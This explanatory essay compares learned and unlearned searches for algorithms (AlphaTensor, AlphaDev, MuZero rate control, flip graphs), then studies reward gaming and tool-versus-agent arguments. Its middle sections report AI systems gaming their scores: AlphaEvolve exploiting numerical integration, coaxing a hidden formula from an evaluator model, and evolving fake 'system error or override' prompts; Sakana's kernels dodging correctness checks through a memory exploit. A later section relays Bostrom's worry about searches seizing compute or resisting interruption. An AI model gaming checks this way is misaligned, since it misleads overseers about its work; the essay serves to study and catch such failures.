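*Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024) used a systematic search with no neural network. Like AlphaDev, it builds a program one instruction at a time, starting from an empty program. Its state is a table of what the registers hold for every possible order of the input. Three different items have six possible orders, so the search begins with six rows and succeeds when every row is sorted. Programs that produce the same table are interchangeable, so the search keeps only one.

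Several hand-written rules guide the search. It drops a program as soon as any row has lost one of its numbers, because no later instruction can restore it. It also computes in advance the shortest way to sort each row on its own, and drops a program if any row can't be sorted in the instructions that remain. The most effective rule counts how many different arrangements are left. For example, one comparator reduces the six arrangements of three items to three. The strictest version of this rule discards any program that leaves more arrangements than the best program one instruction shorter.

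The table compares this search with the AlphaDev team's published figures because AlphaDev's full code wasn't available. The enumeration ran on an ordinary computer, while AlphaDev ran on TPUs. AlphaDev-S started from a sorting network.

| Items | Time, enumeration | Time, AlphaDev | Time, AlphaDev-S | Programs, enumeration | Programs, AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 seconds | 6 minutes | 0.4 seconds | 7,000 | 400,000 |
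| 4 | 2.4 seconds | 30 minutes | 0.6 seconds | 70,000 | 1 million |
| 5 | 11 minutes | 17.5 hours | 5.75 hours | 6 million | 6 million |

Enumeration was faster than AlphaDev, by a factor of about 95 even at five items. But the last two columns show that AlphaDev examined almost 60 times as many programs as enumeration at three items and only about as many at five. If that trend continued, a learned search would examine fewer programs than enumeration on longer lists, but three sizes are too few to rely on. The enumeration times also come from the strictest setting, which can discard some of the shortest programs.

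With looser settings, the method gives guarantees that AlphaDev can't. It found all 5,602 shortest programs for sorting three items, up to symmetry, which made it possible to time them all and keep the fastest. For four items, a two-week search ruled out every program of 19 instructions, not counting loads and stores. The minimum is therefore 20, or 28 with the eight loads and stores. The classic network has 28 instructions, so AlphaDev, which tied the human benchmark at four items, could not have done better under these rules. Mankowitz and colleagues had considered such a proof infeasible beyond three items.

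Ullrich and Hack also show how much the formulation of a problem can matter. They gave the three-item sort to a general-purpose constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions. With one statement of the goal, the solver took 232 seconds. Forbidding two comparisons in a row, one of AlphaDev's pruning rules, cut this to 10 seconds. Also fixing the order in which a comparison names its registers cut it to 0.9 seconds, a speedup of more than 200 times overall. Adding another AlphaDev rule, which forbids reading registers that hold no value yet, slowed the solver to 54 seconds. No version solved the four-item problem in full, even with a week of computing on a larger machine.

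### Walking between correct algorithms

Counting the remaining arrangements works for sorting because a good program reduces them fairly steadily. TensorGame has no equally simple measure of progress. In Strassen's algorithm, for example, the number of non-zero cells rises before it falls to zero. This makes a learned evaluation look more necessary for matrix multiplication. *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022) avoids the difficulty by changing the game. Its search starts from a complete, correct algorithm, such as the school method, and changes it in small steps that keep it correct.

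A step called a flip works on two multiplications that share a factor. In the school method for 2 × 2 matrices, a₁b₁ and a₁b₂ share a₁:

| | Product | Added to | Subtracted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | a₁b₁ | c₁ | |
| Before | a₁b₂ | c₂ | |
| After | a₁(b₁ + b₂) | c₁ | |
| After | a₁b₂ | c₂ | c₁ |

After the flip, c₁ receives a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ − a₁b₂, which is a₁b₁ as before, and c₂ still receives a₁b₂. The number of multiplications hasn't changed, but the new factor b₁ + b₂ can match a factor in another multiplication and make other flips possible.

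Sometimes a flip leads to an algorithm that allows a reduction. Suppose an algorithm contains the products a₁b₁, a₁b₂ and a₁(b₁ + b₂). The third is the sum of the first two, so the algorithm can use that sum instead of computing the third product, which saves one multiplication.

The flip graph has a point for every correct algorithm and a line for every flip or reduction. Algorithms that differ only by a symmetry share a point. For 2 × 2 matrices modulo 2, the part connected to the school method has 272 points, and Strassen's algorithm is eight steps from the school method. For larger matrices the graph is too big to map in full, so the program takes random steps and accepts any reduction it finds. The program uses arithmetic modulo 2 because there are fewer possible factors, so two products are more likely to share one.

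The walk needs almost no memory, and a C program can take 100 million steps within minutes. For 3 × 3 matrices, more than 95% of walks of 10 million steps reduced the school method's 27 multiplications to 23, the best known since 1976. For larger sizes, the researchers kept a pool of 20,000 algorithms at each level and started new walks from those.

Starting from the school method alone, this procedure reached 47 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices modulo 2, matching AlphaTensor's most famous result. For 4 × 4 by 4 × 5 it reached 60 modulo 2, against AlphaTensor's 63. It matched or beat the best known counts for all sizes up to 5 × 5 except 5 × 5 itself, where it stopped at 97 and AlphaTensor had found 96. When the researchers started the walk from AlphaTensor's algorithm, it reached 95 within seconds.

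The learned search had therefore reached a region of the 5 × 5 problem that random walks from the school method missed, and random steps quickly found a better algorithm nearby. Elsewhere, a random walk did at least as well as a week of training on specialised chips. This worked because people had found moves that keep an algorithm correct at every step, whereas a player in TensorGame has no usable algorithm until the last move.

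### Records since 2022

Kauers and Moosbauer tried to carry their modulo 2 algorithms over to ordinary arithmetic with Hensel lifting, which turns a solution modulo 2 into one modulo 4, then modulo 8 and so on, until they could guess the exact numbers and check them. The first step failed for every one of their more than 100,000 algorithms with 47 multiplications. The lifting worked for a 5 × 5 algorithm with 97 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best in ordinary arithmetic.

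The table lists the main results for the two square sizes. A blank means that the work brought no improvement there.

| Date | Work | 4 × 4, modulo 2 | 4 × 4, ordinary arithmetic | 5 × 5, modulo 2 | 5 × 5, ordinary arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | Strassen and later searches | 49 | 49 | 98 | 98 |
| October 2022 | AlphaTensor | 47 | | 96 | |
| December 2022 | Kauers and Moosbauer | | | 95 | 97 |
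| Early 2025 | Moosbauer and Poole | | | 93 | 93 |
| May 2025 | AlphaEvolve | | 48, with complex numbers | | |
| Mid-2025 | Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic | | 48, without complex numbers | | |

Moosbauer and Poole reached 93 multiplications by confining the random walk to algorithms with certain symmetries, which left far fewer to explore. *Consequences of the Moosbauer-Poole Algorithms* (2025) builds on their result with further flip-graph searches. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs, made the first improvement on Strassen's 49 multiplications outside arithmetic modulo 2. Its algorithm uses complex numbers as weights. AlphaTensor could not have found it with any amount of training, because TensorGame allowed only whole numbers. Later in 2025, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic published a version without complex numbers, cited in *Exploring Commutative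 Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs* (2025).

Both learned and unlearned searches have set records since 2022, often starting from each other's results. These records are upper bounds that may fall again. In October 2025, *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* still compared flip-graph results for larger formats such as 5 × 5 by 5 × 6.

### What AlphaTensor's own tests can separate

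The team's tests on 4 × 4 matrices, which removed one component of AlphaTensor at a time, are also relevant because some of those components depend on human knowledge of the problem. The changes of basis, sign flips and shuffles use symmetries that mathematicians already knew, and the synthetic examples rely on the team's insight that tensors are easy to build from known pieces. Removing the synthetic examples hurt performance the most.

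Removing the system's own games from its training data raised the count from 49 to 60. This large loss is the closest the tests come to measuring the value of reinforcement learning. But that version still used tree search, guided by a network that Fawzi and colleagues had trained on the synthetic examples. Every version listed used both search and a trained network, so the tests don't show how much each contributed.

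The losses also aren't shares of the achievement. The six add up to 45 multiplications, three times the 15 that separate the complete system from the school method, because the parts depend on one another and removing any important one disables much of the rest. This player seems to have needed nearly all of its components to do well in TensorGame. The flip graph reached the same 49 multiplications, and 47 modulo 2, in a different game without any of the learned components.

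### Learning rate control from examples

For video, the clearest evidence about formulation is that the MuZero team's run failed when it used a fixed penalty instead of self-competition. The player was nearly the same in both cases, so whether the learning worked at all depended on the scoring rule.

There is less evidence on whether the learned search was needed. Mao and colleagues' earlier system tackled much the same problem without a tree search. An optimizer found a good sequence of QPs for each training video, and a neural network learned to imitate those choices. They reported a median bitrate reduction of 8.5% against libvpx with no loss of quality. MuZero's controller reduced bitrate by 4.72% on average, or 6.28% in its augmented form.

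These figures don't show that imitation is better, because the two teams used different videos and encoder speeds, and one reported a median while the other reported a mean. Suppose a controller saves 10% on clips with a sudden scene change and 2% on clips of a person talking. It would save 6% on average on a test set with equal numbers of each. If nine clips in ten showed a person talking, the same controller's average would be 2.8% and its median 2%. Both teams also measured savings against libvpx, which leaves more room for improvement on some clips and at some settings than at others. To rank the controllers, someone would have to run both on the same clips with the same encoder version and settings. Until then, nobody can say whether MuZero's search was worth using over the simpler method.

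### What "from scratch" means

Mankowitz and colleagues write that AlphaDev discovered its sorting algorithms "from scratch" and always learns with no previous knowledge. This is accurate in that, for lists of three to five items, AlphaDev started each game with an empty program and saw no human sorting routines. But people had chosen the instructions, ruled out many useless moves, written tests that cover every possible order and decided how to score speed.

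The psychologist Gary Marcus made a similar objection in 2018 to DeepMind's description of AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero as learning from a blank slate. He argued that people had built much into the programs, including the tree search, which wasn't learned from data, and a network structure suited to a board. He saw their success as evidence for combining learning with built-in structure.

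The best reply to Marcus's list is that what AlphaZero was given is general. AlphaGo Zero used the Go board's symmetry under rotation and reflection. AlphaZero dropped this because chess and shogi lack the symmetry, and it still beat AlphaGo Zero at Go. The same search and learning procedure then worked in all three games, though nobody had told it what a good position looks like. "From scratch" in this sense means without human strategy, and Marcus's list doesn't refute that claim.

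The case for learned search is weaker for the engineering systems. AlphaTensor went back to using symmetries and did much worse without them. AlphaDev's pruning rules encode facts about assembly programs, and for lists of six to eight items it also trained on correct programs. Still, the cold-started AlphaDev-S had the same instructions, rules and tests as AlphaDev and never produced a correct sort, so these weren't enough by themselves. Ullrich and Hack did succeed from an empty program without learning, but only after working out by hand which partial programs were worth keeping, something AlphaDev's network had to learn from its own games.

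## Can such a system score well in ways its designers did not intend?

A player that learns from its own games learns whatever the score rewards, and the score can be wrong in two ways. In a proxy failure, the reward measures something other than what people want. In an evaluator failure, the evaluator accepts a result it should reject.

In the number game, where the player has to turn 1 into 10, a program can score well in two ways the designers did not intend. If doubling uses more power than adding, a reward that counts instructions is still highest for the shortest program, even when a longer one uses less power. This is a proxy failure if the engineer cares about power. The player can also exploit an evaluator that compares only the last three binary digits of the answer. In binary, 10 is 1010 and 2 is 0010, so both end in 010, and a player who doubles once wins with a one-move program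 that gives the wrong answer. A stricter evaluator would reject that program but still accept the one that wastes power, because its answer is correct, so the engineer has to change the reward or examine the result.

### What the written scores leave out

An incorrect algorithm cannot finish a game of TensorGame, because the evaluator subtracts whole numbers exactly and checks that every cell is zero. This guarantee holds only for the arithmetic the evaluator uses. Modulo 2, a cell that contains 2 counts as zero. The modulo 2 check correctly accepts AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication algorithm for that arithmetic, but it would be a faulty evaluator for algorithms meant to work on ordinary numbers.

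TensorGame's reward is easier to fault than its evaluator because it counts multiplications and ignores additions. If an addition takes as long as a multiplication, applying Strassen's algorithm once and multiplying the blocks by the school method is faster than using the school method throughout only when the blocks have side m of at least 8. Strassen's algorithm then takes 14m³ + 11m² operations, and the school method takes 16m³ − 4m². For two 8 × 8 matrices, Strassen's takes 1,072 operations and the school method 960, while for two 32 × 32 matrices, Strassen's takes 60,160 and the school method 64,512. The reward also ignores rounding errors, so AlphaTensor's 49-multiplication algorithms for 4 × 4 matrices all earn the same return although their errors differ widely.

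AlphaDev's proxy for speed was also weaker than its correctness test. Testing every possible input order prevents the evaluator from accepting an incorrect fixed-length sort, but program length is a poor guide to speed once a routine has to branch.

In rate control, the evaluator measures a real file and compares the decoded video with the original, so there is little room to fake a score. But PSNR depends only on the mean squared error, not on how visible the errors are. If a compressed picture is five brightness levels too light everywhere, its mean squared error is 25. If 1% of its pixels are wrong by 50 levels and the rest are perfect, the mean squared error is also 25, so both pictures have a PSNR of 34.2 dB. Few viewers would notice the first fault, but many would notice the second if the bad pixels were all on somebody's face. This may be why most of MuZero's bitrate saving disappeared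 when the team held VMAF constant instead of PSNR.

The MuZero run with a fixed penalty seems to have learned badly rather than learned to exploit the reward. The reward did increase with unused bits, and the player left most of its bit budget unused. But a player that exploited this by making small files could still have got about as much quality from each bit as libvpx did. According to the appendix by Mandhane and colleagues, this one needed at least 1.4 times as many bits as libvpx for equal quality on all three measures.

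### Scores from a physical machine

A count, such as the number of instructions in a program, depends only on the written answer, so everyone who counts gets the same number. A running time also depends on the chip's clock speed, the data already in its fast memory and the other programs running on it, none of which appear in the rules of the game.

A search can reward luck. Suppose it times 1,000 equally fast programs once each, with a typical random error of 1%. The winner will probably look about 3% faster than it is, even though the search has found no improvement. Mankowitz and colleagues guard against this by repeating their timings. AlphaDev's latency predictions can add another error, because a program that the network overrates can win the search, and only a real measurement afterwards corrects the network.

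A search can also come to depend on a feature of the machine that nobody meant to include. The best-known examples are from evolved hardware, where a program varies a circuit at random, tests each version on real components and keeps the best. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson used a chip whose logic cells a computer can rewire. He rewarded circuits for telling a low tone from a high one and gave them no clock, the regular pulse that synchronizes ordinary digital circuits.

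The search found a small circuit that performed the task. Some of its cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit got worse when Thompson fixed their values, so it must have relied on physical interactions inside the chip that digital designers normally prevent. It also performed worse on another part of the same chip and outside the temperatures at which it had evolved. Thompson had left out the clock to let the search use the chip's physics, so he was partly looking for a circuit that depended on physical effects. But he had scored the circuits on only one part of one chip, so the search favored circuits that suited that part.

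*The Evolved Radio and Its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, 2002) describes a search that rewired transistors on a board to make an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regular signal. Some of the high-scoring circuits generated no signal. They used the board's wiring as an aerial to pick up radio signals from nearby computers, then amplified them. These circuits scored well because the evaluator measured the output and did not check where the oscillation came from.

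Like Thompson's circuit, AlphaTensor's timed algorithms lost much of their advantage on a different chip. But the designers wanted the algorithms to fit the chip they were timed on, and the player could affect that chip only by choosing which blocks to combine. No move in TensorGame could change the timing program or the matrices it used.

### Loopholes in wider searches

That protection weakens when the player writes programs. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried the program-writing system AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search found flaws in the evaluator instead of genuine solutions. This sometimes happened because the evaluator only approximated a condition that has to hold everywhere. For example, if a function must never be negative but the evaluator checks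 it at only 1,000 points, it can pass while dipping below zero between them.

The clearest case is the first problem the team tried. It asks for a function f that makes this ratio as large as possible:

min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx, divided by (∫ |f(x)| dx)².

The numerator is the smallest overlap between f and a copy of itself shifted by between 0 and 1. Mathematicians had found a function that scores 0.37 and proved that none can exceed 0.411. The evaluator estimated the integrals numerically, and the team let AlphaEvolve propose any function. It always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and got an impossibly high score. In a simple version of this trick, a program estimates an area from 100 sample points, and a function with a very thin spike at each point appears to have a large area but has almost none.

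The researchers could tell that such scores were false because they exceeded the proven ceiling, but a false score of 0.40 would have passed for a new record. For another attempt, they recommend allowing only bounded step functions that are constant over intervals of a fixed width. The overlap of these functions changes linearly between shifts that are multiples of the width, so a program can find the minimum exactly. The researchers had already used this restriction to improve the known bounds on several related problems.

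The team also tested evaluators that contain a language model. In a guessing game, AlphaEvolve's programs earned 1,000 points for identifying a hidden function, but lost 1 point for each function value they requested and 10 for each question they put to a model that had the answer and instructions not to reveal it. Scoring one program took hundreds of calls to the model, so the team used a very cheap one, and certain questions led it to include the formula in its reply. Soon the best programs were the ones that extracted the formula fastest. Georgiev and colleagues then accepted only "yes" or "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". This stopped the leak, but the model's answers to harder questions were often wrong.

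In a logic puzzle, the evaluator scored a correct strategy too low and gave full marks to one that sidestepped the puzzle. Three guards, one truthful, one lying and one who is truthful only about a particular door, stand before doors that hide $0, $100 and $110. The program may ask two yes-or-no questions before it opens a door, and its score is its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors. Cheap language models played the guards. Within minutes AlphaEvolve found a strategy that is logically certain to win $110, but it scored only $83 because the models misunderstood its convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised this to $94. The search then produced messages that announced a system error or an override and told the guard to answer truthfully, and one of these scored the full $110. The team learned what had happened by reading the prompts and the comments in the evolved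 code.

### Sakana AI's hundredfold speed-ups

In February 2025 Sakana AI, a start-up backed by Nvidia, announced the AI CUDA Engineer. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, and a kernel is a program that runs on one. The system used language models to write kernels for common machine-learning operations and speed them up over many rounds. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

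Outside users found the problem within days by running and reading the kernels. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to a news story reposted as Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*. In the same story, Lucas Beyer of OpenAI points to a subtle error in the company's code and says the wildly different results of its two benchmark runs should have been a warning. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that another user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had avoided the correctness check.

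Sakana AI confirmed this the same week. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company said that a memory exploit in the evaluation code had "in a number of cases, allowed it to avoid checking for correctness". Such an exploit can be simple. KernelBench, the usual benchmark for kernels written by language models, runs the correct reference program first and the new kernel second. As *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out, the new kernel can fetch the reference's result instead of computing its own. Copying the result takes almost no time, so the new kernel appears to be enormously faster.

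The same audit lists two KernelBench tasks whose tests hardly depend on the input. One, a proxy failure, applies softmax, which turns n numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1, and then takes the mean. The mean is always 1/n, so a kernel that simply returns 1/n is correct and extremely fast but useless. The other, an evaluator failure, subtracts 2 from each number and replaces negative results with zero. If all the test inputs lie between 0 and 1, a kernel that always returns zero passes, although it would fail on an input of 5.

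Sakana AI's researchers later measured the effect of such flaws. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) report that a new version of their system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, and 1.49 times after they removed the contaminated tasks. Some kernels that passed KernelBench's checks had false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates AI systems, had already identified problems in about 40 of the benchmark's 250 tasks, including slow reference programs that made any competing program look fast.

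### How to catch a false score

Designers can guard against unintended ways of scoring well with exact checks, tests that the search never used, and human review of its output. The table shows how much each of the three systems relied on these safeguards.

| | AlphaTensor | AlphaDev | MuZero rate control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact checks | Subtraction in whole numbers | Every possible order for short sorts, but only 80 inputs for VarInt | Exact file size, but no exact check of perceived quality |
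| Fresh tests | Best algorithms timed again on up to 17 machines, and tried on another chip and other matrix sizes | Final timing on 100 machines, library benchmarks on three processors | 3,062 new clips, four new target bitrates, two other measures of quality |
| Human reading | Researchers explained the speed-ups and turned one pattern into a general proof | Researchers proved the swap and copy moves, and LLVM's reviewers read the C++ code | Researchers studied single clips frame by frame, and engineers added rules for slideshows |

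An exact check is the strongest of the three where one exists, and people can sometimes build one from an approximate score. For the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one, Georgiev and colleagues rewarded arrangements with little overlap. A computer's limited precision rarely allows an overlap of exactly zero, so they accepted a total below about 10⁻²⁰ and then showed mathematically that an exact arrangement exists nearby. For a problem about sets of points that contain a line in every direction, they had one of AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional constructions proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proofs in four and five dimensions were too hard to formalize, so the team checked them by hand.

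GPU kernels are harder to check because many threads run at once. The audit of KernelBench found a kernel that the benchmark had graded as correct even though its threads used shared results without the necessary safeguard. Such a program can pass one run and fail the next. *KernelArmor* (2026) describes a system that tries to establish memory and thread safety for all permitted inputs instead of sampling a few. Its evaluation of 1,370 kernels repeatedly found that the surrounding code accepted inputs the optimized kernel could not handle. Some kernels passed only under stated assumptions about how other code calls them.

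Fresh tests are more widely available, but they work only if they differ from the tests in the reward. AlphaEvolve's program for a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was scored only on grids whose side length is a perfect square. It was optimal on those grids and inconsistent on others. KernelBench tested each kernel on only one input configuration. Lange and colleagues built a replacement benchmark that varies the inputs and starting values and times each kernel in several ways. On the new benchmark's tasks, the best kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's.

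Lange and colleagues also used language models to look for errors in kernels before testing them on a GPU. On small sets of 30 kernels each, these checkers were right 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the type of error. Suppose 50 of 100 new kernels are wrong and a checker judges 80% of each group correctly. It would pass 40 correct kernels and ten wrong ones. If nothing else tested them, a search that rewards speed could favor the wrong ones. Lange and colleagues therefore use the checkers only to decide which kernels to test on the hardware.

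People can catch a proxy failure that every automatic test misses by reading what the system produced, but only if it is readable. A person can follow AlphaDev's 17 instructions line by line. MuZero's rate controller is a neural network, so engineers can inspect only the QPs it chooses and the resulting videos. Its habit of using too many bits on slideshow transitions was discovered when YouTube was already using it.

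## By which tests are these systems tools rather than agents?

One well-known test for telling tools from agents is whether a person decides to use a system's output before it affects anyone. AlphaTensor's matrix algorithms and AlphaDev's sorting programs met this condition, but libvpx applies the video rate controller's QPs without anyone looking at them first.

### Who acts on the answer

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized a charity that worked on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical computer far more intelligent than people in every relevant way. He thought the institute had simply assumed that an AGI would be an agent, and he offered Google Maps as a counterexample. It scores many routes and shows the best one, which the driver is free to ignore.

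He described both kinds of program as having two steps. Each first calculates which action A would maximize a quantity P, given a data set D. A tool then describes A to the user, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives, whereas an agent carries A out. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can run the same software as a tool or an agent. Watson, IBM's question-answering program, acted as an agent when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its best answers with a score for each.

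Under this test, maximizing a score doesn't make a program an agent. AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and MuZero all maximize a return, so whether they count as agents depends on what happens after they calculate an action. During training, AlphaTensor plays its moves in TensorGame without human approval, as an agent might. But each move only subtracts one block of numbers from another, as the search already does when it examines the move, and nothing outside the program changes. For 4 × 4 matrices, the output is a list of 49 moves with 48 numbers each, and people decide what to do with it.

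AlphaDev also sends some of its programs to real machines for timing. Karnofsky's definition allows this, since a tool may have a fixed, safe set of actions for collecting more data. He also argued that a program that improves itself need not become an agent, because the process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a new tool. AlphaTensor's training loosely fits that description. It improved its own play for 600,000 steps and then stopped, although it changed only its network's weights and never its own code.

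By this test, the rate controller is an agent, because it picks a QP and libvpx immediately encodes the frame with it. In principle, engineers could make it a tool by having it propose QPs for approval. But each choice depends on the size and quality of the frames already encoded, so somebody would have to approve the QPs one at a time during encoding. At ten seconds per approval, a five-second clip at 30 frames per second would take 25 minutes.

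Karnofsky had written that nearly all software can run as a tool and usually does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that year that most software acts without the user's approval, as when a computer reallocates its memory or a car adjusts its fuel mixture.

Karnofsky's test therefore separates the rate controller from AlphaTensor, but it also groups the controller with libvpx's older formulas, which choose a QP and apply it, and with thermostats, which switch on the heating without a person's approval. In the published tests, the trained controller also hardly performed the first step of either recipe, because it chose its QPs without any search.

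### How hard the system searches

Yudkowsky's deeper objection concerned the calculation itself. A route planner can't examine every possible route, so it relies on shortcuts, and the route it returns depends on those shortcuts as well as on the score. He compared the problem to a Rubik's Cube. Counting the moves in a given solution is easy, but there is no known perfect measure of how far a scrambled cube is from being solved. By his account, researchers needed about 15 years to prove that some position requires at least 20 moves and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20.

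TensorGame has the same difficulty. Its rules don't determine which of the 14,235 equally short algorithms for 4 × 4 matrices a search will find first. This is harmless here because they all multiply matrices correctly.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a strong enough search can itself be dangerous. He divided advanced AI systems into oracles, which answer questions; genies, which carry out commands; sovereigns, which pursue open-ended goals; and tools, which their designers don't intend to be goal-directed. Narrow oracles with superhuman abilities already exist, and *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of his chapter, gives the calculator as an example.

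Bostrom saw two ways for a powerful search to go wrong even if its designers think of it as a tool. It may find a solution that satisfies the stated criterion in a way nobody wanted. It may also cause trouble before it finds any solution, because a sophisticated program may plan its own work, deciding what data to gather and how to use its computer. Such a plan could include acquiring more computing power or preventing people from interrupting it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues against Karnofsky's proposal, quotes Bostrom's remark that such plans "come into view" once the software's abilities are high enough. A person who reviews only the final answer would be too late to stop a harmful step in the search.

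AlphaTensor has a little control over its own search, because at each move MCTS decides which continuation receives the next of its 800 simulations. But the designers set the number 800, and no move in TensorGame can change it. However well the player plans, its plans cannot include getting a bigger computer, because they consist only of lists of numbers to subtract. Bostrom's second danger therefore requires a search that can act on its own resources and is strong enough to work out why that would help.

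Bostrom also doubted that avoiding an agent-like design makes a system safer. An explicit agent structure can make a system more predictable, because people can examine its goals separately from its beliefs about the world. The rate controller supports his view. Its training goal was a one-line formula that anyone could read and criticize, but the trained network contains no such formula, so engineers could learn how it would handle slideshows only by watching it.

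### One attempt or many

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski proposed dividing optimizers into two kinds. A selection process examines many candidates and keeps the best. A control process, such as a thermostat or a missile's guidance system, has to act as events unfold and can't undo its actions. Demski gave examples but no formal definition, so some systems will fall between the two.

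AlphaTensor and AlphaDev are selection processes, since a failed game wastes only computing time. The rate controller on YouTube is a control process, because libvpx moves on to the next frame once it has used the bits. MuZero's training combined both. The search selected each QP by comparing 200 simulated continuations, but the choice was then final and affected the rest of the clip, as in a control process. The same clip came back later with the same target, so the network could learn from its mistakes. The team switched off the search for its tests, leaving a controller that a selection process had produced.

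An algorithm found by search is safer in one respect, because people can inspect it before anything depends on it. They have to trust a controller in advance, based on its record. But a controller isn't always riskier. A faulty sorting routine in the C++ library would affect every program that calls it, whereas a badly chosen quantization parameter spoils one video frame and the frames that copy from it.

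### Where the player stands

Demski and Scott Garrabrant drew a further distinction in 2018 under the name "embedded agency". Someone playing a video game is outside the game. They get information through the screen and act through the controls, and nothing in the game can rewire their brain. A person or robot acting in the real world is part of that world, so the world can change it. It is also smaller than the world, so it can't hold a complete model of it.

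Reinforcement learning theory treats the agent as separate from its environment, and the three DeepMind systems come close to matching this. AlphaTensor's network is not part of the tensor it decomposes, and no choice of quantization parameter (QP) can alter the video-compression controller's weights. But this separation is only as reliable as the computers that maintain it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that there is no hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only layers between them, and that an algorithm can do more as it learns to model and control more of those layers.

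The essay takes its example, Google Maps, from Karnofsky. Google Maps only gives advice, but drivers follow it, and their movements change the traffic that its next recommendations depend on. A shortcut may become congested because Google Maps recommended it. The rate controller applies its own decisions, but it affects its future inputs less than Google Maps does. The QP it chooses changes how a video looks but has no significant effect on which video somebody uploads next.

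### The training system and the product

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler argued for picturing advanced AI as a collection of services, each performing a task within limits on its scope, time and resources, rather than as a single mind that pursues goals. He pointed out that learning and competence are separable. A system can keep doing a task well after it stops learning, so the process that produced it may have properties that the system itself lacks.

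| Question | AlphaTensor and AlphaDev in training | The algorithms they produced | Rate controller in training | Rate controller as tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it learn? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Does it search? | Yes | No | Yes, 200 simulations per frame | No |
| Does it apply its own choices? | Yes, inside the game | Only the fixed steps that people put into use | Yes, on training clips | Yes, on every frame |
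| Can it try again? | Yes | It has nothing to choose | Yes, in a later game | No |

The training systems have much in common, but their products differ. The algorithms AlphaTensor found would work just as well if DeepMind deleted AlphaTensor. The rate controller's product is the network itself, because YouTube needs a new decision for every frame of every new video.

The table also shows that no system combined search with lasting influence on the world. AlphaTensor and AlphaDev searched extensively, but their moves had no effect outside the game. The controller affects the videos people watch, but the tested version did not search. Engineers could combine the two by leaving MuZero's search on at YouTube, but the system could still only choose numbers between 0 and 255.

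Drexler's description suits all three systems, including the controller that counts as an agent under Karnofsky's test. Each performs a bounded task, and its failures do limited damage. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, Drexler expected AI services to fail mostly through ordinary bugs that testing misses, and he worried more about people misusing them. The slideshow problem was such a bug, and engineers fixed it with a few rules. His argument is weaker as a forecast, since it depends on people continuing to build services with narrow tasks.

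### What keeps each system bounded

The tests draw on different properties, and the three systems have them in different degrees.

| Limit | AlphaTensor | AlphaDev | MuZero rate control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited moves | Three lists of whole numbers from −2 to 2, for at most 125 moves | Selected x86 instructions, added only at the end of the program | One QP from 0 to 255 per frame |
| Closed environment | A tensor, plus a timing server in the speed experiments | Registers and memory holding test inputs, plus timing machines | A clip and an encoder in training; on YouTube, videos that people watch |
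| Exact checking | Complete | Complete for fixed-length sorts; 80 inputs for VarInt | Exact for file size, but not for how the picture looks |
| Human review | Before anyone uses an algorithm | Before LLVM accepted the code | Before launch, but not of single QPs |
| No information about people or the wider world | Sees only numbers from the game | Sees only its program and the values it produces | Sees statistics about frames, but not the pictures or the viewers |
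| Goals that end with the game | The return covers one game | The return covers one program | The return covers one clip |

The games are simple enough to work out what would happen if the designers dropped one limit and kept the rest.

If AlphaTensor could use any number in its lists, it could find better algorithms, such as AlphaEvolve's with 48 multiplications. The exact check would still work as long as the computer stored the new numbers exactly. DeepMind has already widened the moves in rate control, where MuZero now also helps to group frames, and the result is still an ordinary video file. For AlphaDev, however, the short list of permitted instructions also helps to keep the environment closed, because an unrestricted x86 program can open files or network connections through the operating system.

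Letting the player act outside the game would weaken several of the other limits. If it could write to the evaluator's memory, it could record a false win, and the check inside the game would prove nothing. AlphaTensor's results could still be verified, because anyone can copy the factors to another computer and repeat the subtraction there. Running times and quality scores would have to be measured again on a machine that the player had never touched. But checking the answer would not reveal what else the player had changed while looking for it.

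Removing exact checking would probably make these systems give wrong answers, not turn them into agents. The loss would be largest for AlphaTensor, because its users rely on the algorithm for every possible pair of matrices. Rate control has never had a complete check of picture quality, but the rest of the design limits the damage. A bad quantization parameter (QP) can waste bits or blur a frame, but it can't produce a file that fails to play.

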